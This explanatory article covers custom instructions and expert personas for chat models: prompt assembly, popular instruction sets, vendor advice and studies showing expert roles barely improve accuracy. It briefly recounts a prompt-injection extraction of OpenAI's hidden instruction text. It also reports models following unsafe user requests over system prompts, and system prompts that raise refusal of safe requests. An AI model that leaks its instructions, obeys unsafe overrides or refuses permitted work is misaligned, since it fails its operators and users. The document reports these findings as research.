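# Custom instructions and expert personas for chat models: what they do to answers, and how well that has been tested

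## What are custom instructions and expert personas?

Custom instructions are instructions that a user of a chat model saves once and the product then adds to every conversation. A chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. An expert persona is an instruction that assigns the model an expert's role, for example "You are a world-class physicist". People often save a persona together with formatting rules, which are instructions about the answer's shape, such as its length or use of headings. Together, the persona and rules make up an instruction set.

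Some users only want shorter replies, or want to avoid repeating details about themselves, such as that they teach eight-year-olds. Others hope that a model told to act as an expert will also know more, reason better or make fewer mistakes. This is much harder to check from one's own chats, and it is what researchers have studied most.

### What the model receives

Saving an instruction does not alter the model itself. Each time the user sends a message, the product puts together a text and passes it to the model, which writes a continuation. The text opens with a system prompt, meaning text placed before the conversation to set the model's behaviour throughout it. The company behind the product writes most of that. The user's saved instructions come next, usually behind a sentence that introduces them, and then the message that the user has just typed. Here is an invented example, complete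 but far shorter than a real one:

> You are the assistant in a chat app. Today is 5 December 2026. Be helpful, and refuse requests for help with building weapons.
>
> The user has saved these instructions for all conversations: You are a world-class physicist. I teach science to 14-year-olds. Keep answers under 150 words and use no headings. If you are unsure of something, tell me.
>
> Why is the sky dark at night?

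The first paragraph comes from the company, the second comes from the user's settings, and only the last line is new. Real products also insert markers that show where each part begins and who wrote it. When the user asks a follow-up question, the product sends all of this again, along with the first answer and the new question, so the model receives the saved paragraph before every reply.

In practice the user's own words, such as a saved persona of one sentence, are a small share of the text the model receives. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) also lists the system prompt, files of project notes, memories from earlier sessions and "skills", short guides that the model can load when a task needs them. One Claude user put the company's system prompt at 1,700 words and the descriptions of its tools, such as web search, at another 16,000.

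Software developers who use a model through its programming interface (API) have no settings page and write the standing text themselves. OpenAI's general prompting guide for developers distinguishes developer messages from user messages and gives the developer's priority when the two conflict. It compares the developer's rules to a function in a program and the user's input to the arguments passed to that function. The order of the parts can also vary. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to its newest models, says that one kind of top-level instruction now goes after the user's input instead of before it. Most experiments on personas use the API, so the researcher controls nearly everything the model receives, unlike a person typing into ChatGPT.

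### The launch of 2023 and the present limits

OpenAI introduced custom instructions on 20 July 2023, first as a trial for paying subscribers outside the UK and the EU. In its launch post, *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023), the company said that users disliked starting every conversation afresh. It gave three examples, none of which involves an expert role. A teacher need not repeat that the class is third-grade science, a programmer can say once that code should not be in Python, and a shopper can have every grocery list allow for six servings. OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT would sometimes overlook the instructions or apply them where the user had not meant it to.

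The original form had one box for what ChatGPT should know about the user and another labelled "How would you like ChatGPT to respond?" (Boston College, *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*). On launch day, the developer known as swyx got the model to reveal the hidden text that OpenAI placed around the first box. *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* (Willison, 2023) published the result. In the hidden text, OpenAI told the model that it would see the profile in every conversation, that the profile was therefore "not relevant to 99% of requests", and that it should "quietly think about" how closely each request related to the profile before answering. This seems meant to prevent the second fault that OpenAI had admitted, in which the model brings the user's job or hobbies into every answer. But it also meant that users who put an important rule in that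 box didn't know the model had been told that the box's contents were seldom relevant.

OpenAI limited custom instructions to 1,500 characters, roughly 250 English words, for three years, and that limit still applied to every user in June 2026. By September, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, it applied only to the Free plan and the cheap Go plan, while Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education users could save 5,000 characters. The page contradicts itself on when a change takes effect. According to one passage, it applies to existing conversations at once; according to another, it applies only to future ones. It is therefore safer to open a new chat each time when comparing answers with and without custom instructions. Unless the user opts out, OpenAI also uses saved instructions to train the model to adapt to them "without overdoing it".

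Claude has more than one place for such text. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes account-wide "Instructions for Claude", which apply to all conversations, and project instructions, which apply only to chats inside one project. Anthropic suggests using project instructions to give Claude a role. A separate feature, styles, controls only tone and format. Anthropic states no character limit there, and one user saved about 25,000 words, nearly all of them notes that Claude had written for its own later conversations. That user paid the ordinary $20 a month. The user estimated that sending this much text through the API would cost about $0.20 a message with a mid-sized Claude model and $0.90 with a large one, or around a quarter of that if the system reuses text it has already processed.

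Gemini's nearest equivalent began as a list of saved facts and preferences. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car" as example entries, and a label under the answer usually shows when Gemini has used the list. Google now treats "instructions for Gemini" as one input to its wider personalization system, and is gradually adding a way for users to turn that system off for a single chat. Users who want a role to apply only to some tasks can use Gems, which Google's *Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps* describes as customized versions of Gemini with their own instructions. Collab365's *Gemini carries custom instructions across more Workspace apps* (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 Google began extending saved preferences from Docs to Gmail, Drive, Chat, Sheets and Slides.

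### What people put in their sets

One of the most popular published sets of custom instructions is ChatGPT AutoExpert, by Dustin Miller. It had 6,674 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub in February 2026, according to the project tracker SourcePulse's page *ChatGPT-AutoExpert*. Its text filled both of ChatGPT's custom instruction boxes, and *AI Prompts I Have Known And Loved*, a GitHub collection of prompts, reprints it as a single piece.

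AutoExpert has the model choose an expert role for each question. Under its rules, the model opens each answer with a table listing the question's field, the closest specific expert role, six keywords, the goal, the model's assumptions and its method. For a question about an itchy rash, the table might include "Medicine > Dermatologist". The remaining rules call for expert terminology and for step-by-step reasoning on complex questions. They forbid apologies, self-references and "expert advice disclaimers". Users can set the length and detail of an answer by typing a code from V=0 (one line) to V=5 (as long and nuanced as possible). Each answer ends with search links to related topics and to a few "tangential, unusual, or fun" ones.

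AutoExpert applies all of these at once, so someone who prefers its answers cannot tell whether the cause is the dermatologist persona, the keywords, the request for reasoning, or the extra length.

A broader sample comes from LessWrong, a forum where AI is a frequent topic. A user called Croissanthology posted *Do you even have a system prompt?*, which urged readers to spend five minutes writing down how they want models to behave. (Forum users often call their custom instructions a system prompt, although the instructions are only part of it.) Readers replied with their own instructions, many of them in full.

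The roles in those sets are usually more elaborate than "You are a physicist". One user tells Claude that it is an expert in a wide range of topics and "a world class coder", and cites its ranking in programming contests as proof. Another asks the model to see the world like Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for research on forecasting, and then to write as if it were two standard deviations smarter than it is. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, uses a role closer to a job description, in which Claude works with Demski on mathematical problems in decision theory, followed by a page of advice on definitions, counterexamples and failed proofs. Demski's set shouldn't be grouped with the two-standard-deviations line as a "persona" and expected to have the same effect, because most of it is instructions on how to do the work, which would still make sense without the role.

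Custom instructions can include many facts about the user. Ozzie Gooen, who runs a research institute on forecasting and uncertainty, lists his age, time zone, weight, height, keyboard layout and exercise equipment alongside his professional interests. Another contributor, niplav, saves a "warmup soup" of rare technical words, hoping the vocabulary alone will push answers toward the right style and level. One set of instructions ends with the statement that all of its points are always relevant, "despite the suggestion" to the contrary, which is evidently a rebuttal to OpenAI's early note about irrelevant profiles.

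Rules on format and length are the most concrete custom instructions and the easiest to check. One user caps replies at 500 words and definitions at 100, and another bans the em dash. Gooen has typed shortcuts, such as "+" to expand the current point and "-" to summarize it. One writer requires the first and last sections of every answer to consist of exactly two words and an ellipsis, presumably to leave the model no room for its usual introduction and summary.

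Many contributors want candour, which mostly means less sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. One set of instructions includes the line "Agreement must be earned through reason". Other contributors ask for a percentage of confidence beside each claim, or for a tag on statements that need checking. AutoExpert bans disclaimers and apologies to address the opposite complaint, that models hedge too much, so a user who combines its lines with those requests is asking the model to express both more doubt and less.

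The last type is appeals and threats, which add pressure but no information about the task. In *ChatGPT for you* (2023), a post on Seth's Blog, the marketing author Seth Godin offered readers text to paste that included the line "Mistakes erode my trust". SourcePulse's *chatgpt-custom-instructions* describes a set by Denis Sergeevitch that combines an expert role with a penalty for wrong answers. More often, people add pressure by writing CRITICAL, MUST and NEVER in capitals. A few people try warmth instead. One LessWrong contributor's instructions open by telling the model that it is "something extraordinary" and invite it to be itself.

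### Why the practice spread, and what the model makers advise

Sets of custom instructions spread easily because they are plain text, take a minute to install, and make answers look different right away, as Godin promised readers they would. That visible change is enough to make people share a set, but it is weak evidence that the answers are better. Contributors to the LessWrong thread disagree on whether their sets help at all.

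The companies that make the models also recommended roles. Google told users to "assign a role", Anthropic supplied the template "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI suggested "You are a world-class Python developer" (quoted in Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025, *Playing Pretend*).

Anthropic made the strongest claims for role prompting. In a guide that was still online in November 2025, it called role prompting "the most powerful way to use system prompts with Claude" and listed "enhanced accuracy" first among its benefits. The evidence on the page was a pair of worked examples. When asked to review a software licence with no role, Claude summarized the terms and judged them standard, but when given the role of General Counsel of a large technology company, it found serious risks and advised against signing.

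The two requests differ in more than the role. In the second, the user also mentions that the software is for the company's core data infrastructure and asks for a professional opinion. In the financial example, the version with a role adds a board meeting and investors who worry about how fast the company is spending its cash. A human analyst given those details would write a different memo, with or without a new job title. The examples are good demonstrations of how to brief a model, but we can't tell from them what the role contributed.

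Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, is more cautious. As of December 2026, it says that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone" and no longer promises accuracy. Its sample role is a helpful coding assistant that specializes in Python, without the description "world-class". Anthropic also advises developers to soften lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than their predecessors did, and such wording may lead them to use a tool when they should not.

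OpenAI's advice on giving models a role has gone back and forth. When the company released its guide to GPT-5.5, The Decoder noted in *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* that role definitions, "once dismissed as outdated", had returned to the top of the recommended structure. In its general guide, as of November 2026, OpenAI still has developers begin with a section called Identity, but that section covers the assistant's purpose, communication style and goals, not its level of expertise. A sample prompt for GPT-5 on the same page begins "You are a world class web developer". The newest guide, for GPT-6.2, covers writing style, coding and completing long tasks, and contains no advice on expert roles.

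Google's guidance has changed the least. Grow with Google's *Prompting best practices* (2026) uses a framework of persona, context, format and task. Training material from Google's cloud division also lists persona among the components of a prompt and includes a question about the persona's strengths. In *Gemini 3 Prompting*, the engineer Schmid recommends putting role definitions in the system instruction or at the very top, to "anchor the model's reasoning process".

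OpenAI and Anthropic now agree that old sets of instructions tend to be too long. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns against carrying over every instruction from an older prompt, since leftover rules can add noise or make answers mechanical. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI tells developers to reconsider lines like "be concise", because the model is already more concise by default. Anthropic cut more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, for its newer models and reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Its staff had found instructions that conflicted within a single request, such as one to document code as appropriate and another to add no comments. The result shows that rules can stay in a prompt after models stop needing them, but it concerns a company's rules for programming, so it does not tell a ChatGPT user which personal preferences to delete.

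### Terms used in testing

Advice in a guide rests on its makers' experience. Experiments need a firmer basis, such as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. One of the two benchmarks that Basil and colleagues used, GPQA Diamond, has 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions are multiple-choice, so a computer can mark every answer against a key.

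A baseline is the same model and question without the instruction being tested. In the invented example above, the baseline for the physicist role is the same text without the sentence "You are a world-class physicist". Deleting the whole saved paragraph would test all of its instructions together. A baseline can also include praise. Basil and colleagues kept GPQA's default system prompt, which already calls the model "a very intelligent assistant", so their comparison measures what an expert role adds to that line.

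Many qualities that people want from a persona, such as depth or clarity, can't be checked against an answer key. To assess them, researchers often use an LLM judge, which is a large language model (LLM) that scores another model's answers.

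## How can a few lines of instruction change an answer?

A saved instruction can affect an answer only by being part of the text that the model continues. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text (a word or part of a word), and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same starting text can therefore lead to different answers. Multiplying the probabilities of all the pieces gives the probability of a whole answer, written p(y | s, x), where y is the answer, s is the instructions and x is the question. In the physicist example above, x is "Why is the sky dark at night?" and s is everything before it. Removing the sentence about the physicist changes s, which can change the probability of every possible answer, by a lot or by almost nothing.

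### Guessing who is writing

That description doesn't explain why the word "physicist" should favour correct physics. The usual explanation starts with pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict the next words in a vast collection of books, web pages and code. Some of that text was written by physicists and some by people who misremember their school physics, so a model can predict the next words better if it picks up clues about the author.

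*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. Type A authors believed one set of statements, type B authors believed another, and a third type believed both sets, including the statements that contradicted each other. Each article was a list of ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and then examined its activations, the numbers it computes to predict the next word. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the activations with 98% accuracy, although the network's training data had no author labels. When Andreas set the activations to their average for type A articles, the network wrote type A statements 89% of the time.

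If z stands for the kind of author, the idea becomes a formula:

p(y | s, x) = Σ_z p(z | s, x) · p(y | z, s, x)

The first factor is the model's weight on each kind of author, given the instructions and the question. The second is the probability that such an author would give answer y. Summing the product of the two over all kinds of author gives the overall probability of y. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a similar sum, in which a prompt changes the weights of the components.

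The equation holds for any model, because it is a rule of probability and z can stand for anything. The claim that real models carry an estimate of something like z, and that a role works mainly by changing that estimate, could still be false. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this claim on Alpaca, an early chat model, with questions that have popular but false answers. A classifier could predict somewhat better than chance whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, using the model's activations at the end of the question, before it had written anything.

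They also trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions, which raised its share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers cut that share to 10%. The training answers didn't contain the facts needed for the other questions, so the training seems to have changed something more general. Part of the rise may come from Alpaca learning to answer "no", which is often right on that benchmark. On a second set of common misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false ones lowered it to 31%.

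### Why harm is easier to produce than gain

Chat models go through a second stage, post-training, in which developers use sample conversations and feedback to make helpful and accurate replies more probable. In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this stage mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model can already write. In their example, a pre-trained model has seen good and bad programs and can write good ones, but often doesn't because good code is not always the most probable continuation. Post-training makes it more probable. The researchers are unsure how complete their account is, and they cite an experiment in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during post-training.

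If this account is broadly right, a chat model already writes mostly as a competent author would before the user saves any instructions. The developers have then already made most of the change that an expert role is meant to produce.

Suppose a model has a competent mode that gets 80% of questions right and a careless mode that gets 40%. By default, it gives the competent mode a weight of 0.9.

| Instruction | Weight on competent mode | Expected score | Change |
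|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76% | – |
| "You are an expert" | 1.0 | 1.0 × 80 + 0.0 × 40 = 80% | +4 points |
| "You are a toddler" | 0.3 | 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52% | −24 points |

Each tenth of weight on the competent mode is worth 4 points. The default weight is 0.9, so the best possible role adds 4 points and the worst takes away 36. If the default weight were 0.5, the same expert role would add 20 points. A role could therefore have helped a poorly trained early model a good deal and still do little for its successor. No role can raise the score above 80%, because the competent mode itself misses the remaining questions.

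The example assumes that a role only changes the weights. A real role may also change how the competent mode answers, for instance by making its answers shorter, and some researchers think that roles interfere with recalling facts. Experiments can test whether low-knowledge roles reduce accuracy that much.

In a parallel from chess, Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on 16 million online games, given as lists of moves without the players' ratings. A classifier could still use the model's activations to tell strong players from weak ones with about 90% accuracy, compared with 69% using an untrained network's activations. Karvonen took the average activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and added or subtracted the resulting "skill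 vector" while the model played. Against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, the model won 69.6% of its games without the vector, 72.3% with it added and 11.9% with it subtracted.

The result was very different when each game began with 20 random moves. The model won only 16.7% of these games unaided, but 43.2% when Karvonen raised the skill signal. Karvonen suggests that the model predicts weak play after random moves because they look like the work of weak players. By analogy, an expert role might help most when the question reads as if nobody in the conversation knows much. This is a guess, because Karvonen edited the activations directly and the chess model can't take instructions in words.

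### Instructions as orders, and their rank

An instruction gives the model a clue about the author, and post-training also teaches the model to follow it. A model that has only been pre-trained treats "Keep answers under 150 words" as text to continue, perhaps with more rules. Even a finished chat model can treat a request this way when the markers of a conversation are missing. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without those markers, it continued with lines from a programming file, as if the request were part of that file.

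In the formula, the second factor, p(y | z, s, x), covers instruction-following, because the same author writes a shorter answer when told to in s. A formatting rule can therefore work without changing the kind of author, and the rules that accompany a role can work well even when the role fails to change the author.

Instructions can conflict, so developers also train models to rank them by source. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives a typical ranking, from highest to lowest priority: the system prompt, the user's message, the earlier conversation, and text from tools such as web search. If a system prompt forbids sharing project details and the model opens an email asking for them, the model should follow the system prompt.

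Models can be trained to rank the system prompt above user messages by giving them examples where the two conflict. For *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), researchers used a Claude model to rewrite half of the user messages so that they conflicted with the system prompt, then rewarded the model being trained for handling the conflict correctly. The aim was for it to reject only the conflicting part of a message and still help with the rest. This learned ranking can fail. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give the user's request too much weight internally, so that they follow an unsafe request over the system prompt.

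Custom instructions fit awkwardly into such a ranking because the user writes them, but the product sends them near the company's own text. Models learn a small, fixed set of source labels, fewer than five according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), and a typical set has no label for custom instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels, from highest to lowest priority: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, each user's settings, the user's message, and data from tools. On a strict reading, a saved limit of 150 words would take priority over a later request for a 1,000-word essay, which few users would want. Some people write in their custom instructions that these override the company's system prompt, but under this ranking that statement would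 have no effect.

Instructions can also lose influence as a conversation grows, even though the product sends them again with each new message. In an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, models drifted from a persona in the system prompt within a few turns, as they gave less attention to that part of the text.

### Knowledge, reasoning, presentation and refusal

An expert role can change which knowledge the model draws on, how much reasoning it writes, how it presents the answer, and whether it answers at all. A test that scores only the final answer cannot separate these effects.

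A role's effect on which knowledge a model uses is clearest when a question is ambiguous. "What causes a weak stroke?" should get one answer from a swimming coach and another from a mechanic. Andreas gave a 2022 version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to fall first, then added that this was incorrect and gave the right explanation. The model gave the correct physics both times, but attributed it to Pat only when Pat was a physicist.

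A role such as "You are a cardiologist" adds no facts that the model lacks. Marks and colleagues compare a model's mistakes to those of a character in a novel who says that water boils at 50°C, perhaps because the novelist believes it. If so, making the character a chemist would not correct the mistake, because the novelist still writes the lines. Other parts of the instructions can supply information, such as the age of a teacher's pupils or notes on a project.

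A model can answer more accurately when it writes out its reasoning, even without new facts, because each line becomes part of the text it continues. To multiply 347 by 28 in one step, a model has to produce 9,716 at once. If it first writes that 347 × 20 is 6,940 and 347 × 8 is 2,776, it only has to add the two numbers. A role that leads the model to write worked solutions could therefore raise accuracy, while one that comes with "no explanations" could lower it. A rule about the visible answer matters less for the many current models that reason at length before that answer begins.

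Presentation covers vocabulary, tone, order and length. A professor and a kindergarten teacher can use very different words to give the same correct explanation of why the night sky is dark. A reader or an LLM judge may prefer one version even though both are equally true.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied refusal. When a system prompt makes a model refuse more unsafe requests, the model may have become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. They separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it wrongly refuses. The function z turns each share into a position on the bell curve. Then

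d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones, and a new system prompt raises those rates to 95% and 18%. Its d′ stays at about 2.56, so the prompt has made the model refuse more readily without making it better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

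Gupta and Tanwisuth found much the same pattern in 13 models. Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. The type of prompt had a far smaller and less consistent effect on d′. More precise wording, with explicit conditions and a default for doubtful cases, also made models refuse more readily, but d′ hardly changed (2.36 for vague prompts, 2.41 for the most precise). The evidence is thin for the newest models, since GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each tested on only 28 to 30 of the requests, compared with 850 for the open models. A small model did the first sorting of the replies, and a human who checked 105 of them agreed with the final labels on only 69%.

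None of these prompts assigned an expert role, but the distinction applies to roles as well. If a doctor role stops a model from refusing medical questions, the model's score on a medical benchmark will rise even though its medical knowledge is the same.

### What changes inside the model

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much system prompts change a model's internal computation. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. They ran 100 general questions through 17 open models, with no system prompt and with each of 20 short ones, and compared the activations layer by layer. They scored similarity from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same pattern, and counted a layer as changed if its score fell below 0.95. The averages below come from the 14 smaller models.

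| Category | One of its four prompts | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

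The 50.3% figure for persona prompts doesn't measure the effect of an expert role alone, because three of the four prompts combine a role with a rule about style. The expert Python programmer, for example, must "only write code, no explanations", and that prompt changed 54.5% of layers. The experiment didn't test the role and the rule separately, but pure formatting rules changed 44.5% of layers, so the rules may account for much of the persona result. The plain expert roles (a cardiologist, a constitutional lawyer, the MIT physicist and a French-trained chef) are all in the domain category, where the average was about half the persona figure and varied widely between models.

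The changes a system prompt makes to a model's layers affect the answer, or at least its format. Usama and Chang replaced the activations in the five most changed layers with those from a run without the system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this altered the answers more than the same swap in the five least changed layers. They measured this by counting the lines that looked like code in answers to ten programming requests, so the test does not show whether the code was any better.

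They conclude from the low safety figure that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them, which probably goes too far. They used 100 general questions, and an instruction to refuse harmful requests has little effect on the answer to a harmless question. Gupta and Tanwisuth, who used harmful requests, found that system prompts changed refusals in every model, so a small internal change can evidently be enough to turn an answer into a refusal.

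Other researchers have looked for persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to particular character traits. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers compute a persona vector by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting groups of answers and taking the difference, much as Karvonen did for chess skill. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

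Chen and colleagues, including Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, system prompts and further training can both move a model along these directions. This supports the idea that a few lines of text can shift a general trait, including the tendency to fabricate. But none of the three traits is expertise, so these findings don't show whether "You are a physicist" improves a model's answers about physics.

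Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly in *The Assistant Axis*, a project under Anthropic's fellowship program and the research program MATS. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They then averaged the models' activations for each role and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. This direction was nearly the same in all three models. Professional roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were towards the other. The models' default Assistant was almost at the professional end.

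That fits the invented example, in which an expert role moves the model only a little from its default and a toddler role moves it a lot. But the axis measures how closely a role resembles the default Assistant, not whether its answers are correct, and Lu and colleagues did not compare accuracy under different roles. Their models were also much less capable than frontier models and ran without a separate reasoning stage.

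They did observe that the models adopted professional roles only weakly. Under a prompt that began "You are a debugger", Alibaba's Qwen 3 still gave its name as Qwen when asked. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. In the role of an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

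## Does telling a model it is an expert make it more accurate?

Giving a recent model an expert role makes little or no difference to its accuracy on questions with a fixed right answer. The first experiments, in 2023, had much more promising results and helped make expert roles popular. Some of the gains were real, but they probably had little to do with expertise.

### Two promising results from 2023

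In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, three examples and had it write a paragraph describing a suitable expert for each request. For "Describe the structure of an atom", it described a physicist who specializes in atomic structure. The model then answered each request with the description placed before it. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with answers written without a description, shown in random order, and preferred the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the plain answer 23% of the time.

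Xu and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct. The expert answers averaged 138 words and the plain ones 108. Xu and colleagues took the extra length as a possible sign of thoroughness, but GPT-4 may have preferred the expert answers only because they were longer. When a generic line asked GPT-3.5 to imagine being an expert in the field, its answers averaged 109 words, so the word "expert" did not cause the extra length.

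The detailed descriptions also gave the model hints about content. The six-sentence description of the physicist mentioned protons, neutrons, electrons, shells, and the electromagnetic and strong nuclear forces. The expert answer ended with those two forces, which the plain answer left out. The description had served as an outline, which a short instruction like "You are a world-class physicist" cannot do.

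A later test of expert prompting measured accuracy instead. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports an average improvement of 1% across several models and reasoning benchmarks, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

Kong, Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on 12 sets of reasoning problems in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023). Before each question, they placed a short exchange in which the user gave GPT-3.5 a role, such as an excellent maths teacher, and the model said it would be glad to help. They sampled several versions of the model's reply and kept the one that seemed most in character. Accuracy rose on 10 of the 12 sets and barely changed on the other two, where it was already above 97%. The table shows six of the sets.

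| Task | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of several names | 23.8% | 53.2% | 84.2% |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 55.2% | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 38.7% | 73.5% | 67.7% |
| AQuA (algebra, five options) | 53.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories) | 75.3% | 76.3% | 83.8% |
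| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 76.0% | 79.6% | 78.2% |

On the first three tasks, GPT-3.5 wrote out its working only when something in the prompt led it to. Both the role and "Let's think step by step" had this effect, and "Let's think step by step" gave the better result on two of the three. Kong and colleagues call the role an implicit trigger for step-by-step reasoning. The role did not have to be an expert; for the coin task, they told the model it was a coin that always knows which side is up.

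The gains on AQuA and SVAMP are harder to attribute to more reasoning. GPT-3.5 already wrote out its reasoning on both, and the step-by-step prompt added at most one point, while the role added 8 to 10. Mathematical expertise also explains little of this gain. On AQuA, the police officer and farmer roles each scored 59.8% and the mathematician role 60.2%, a difference of one question out of 254. On SVAMP, the mathematician and police officer roles tied at 82.3%, although the doctor role fell slightly below the baseline. Only the maths teacher role did better than the police officer role on both.

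Much of the gain may have come from the opening exchange. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 scored 60.8% with the teacher role but no reply to it. Adding a generic reply offering help raised the score to between 69% and 76%, and the in-character reply, which also restated the task, raised it to 84.2%. A role saved in custom instructions normally comes without such an exchange. With only "From now on, you are a math teacher" before the question, the score on AQuA rose by 3.6 points, or nine questions.

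### 162 roles and no role

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested far more roles, on questions that mostly call for knowledge. They used 2,410 questions on 26 subjects, from law to college physics, taken from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Of the 162 roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. The final version, published in November 2024, covers nine open models from four families (Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5).

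None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy over asking the question without a role. Most made no detectable difference, and some lowered accuracy, as "ecologist" did with Mistral. None of the roles had a detectable effect on two Qwen models, one about ten times the size of the other.

Matching the role to the subject helped very slightly. For example, a model told it was a lawyer did better on law questions than one told it was a doctor, but matching roles beat non-matching ones by an average of only 0.4 percentage points, or four more correct answers per thousand. Telling the model whom it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer") worked a little better than telling it who it was.

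Zheng and colleagues also asked how much a user could gain by choosing the best role for each question. Accuracy rose considerably when they picked the best of all 162 roles in hindsight, but luck alone can produce a large gain this way. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options, and each new role makes it guess again. With ten roles, the chance that at least one guess is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. With 162 roles, it is practically 100%. Real answers under different roles are not independent guesses, so this example exaggerates the effect, but picking the best role afterwards would raise the score even if no role made the model more accurate.

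Zheng and colleagues tested whether a good role can be picked in advance. They tried choosing the role whose wording was most similar to the question, training a classifier to recognize the question's subject, and training another to predict the best role directly. Most of these methods did only marginally better than picking a role at random, and with Qwen they did worse. AutoExpert relies on a similar choice, but it has the model name an expert for each question, which Zheng and colleagues did not test.

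They concluded that the effect of a role may be largely random, but it is not the same as the effect of rewording a prompt. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more between personas than between paraphrases in every model and every dataset. Roles do change answers, but on factual questions the changes rarely improve overall accuracy.

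### The Wharton study

Zheng and colleagues tested open models, and many MMLU questions are at school or college level. Basil and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, used harder questions and six commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65%, and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

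Basil and colleagues tested twelve versions of the prompt. One was the baseline, and eight told the model it was "a world-class expert" in a field, from physics to history. The other three implied little knowledge: a layperson with no training in the subject, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered every question 25 times per prompt, which gave 4,950 answers per prompt and model on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro.

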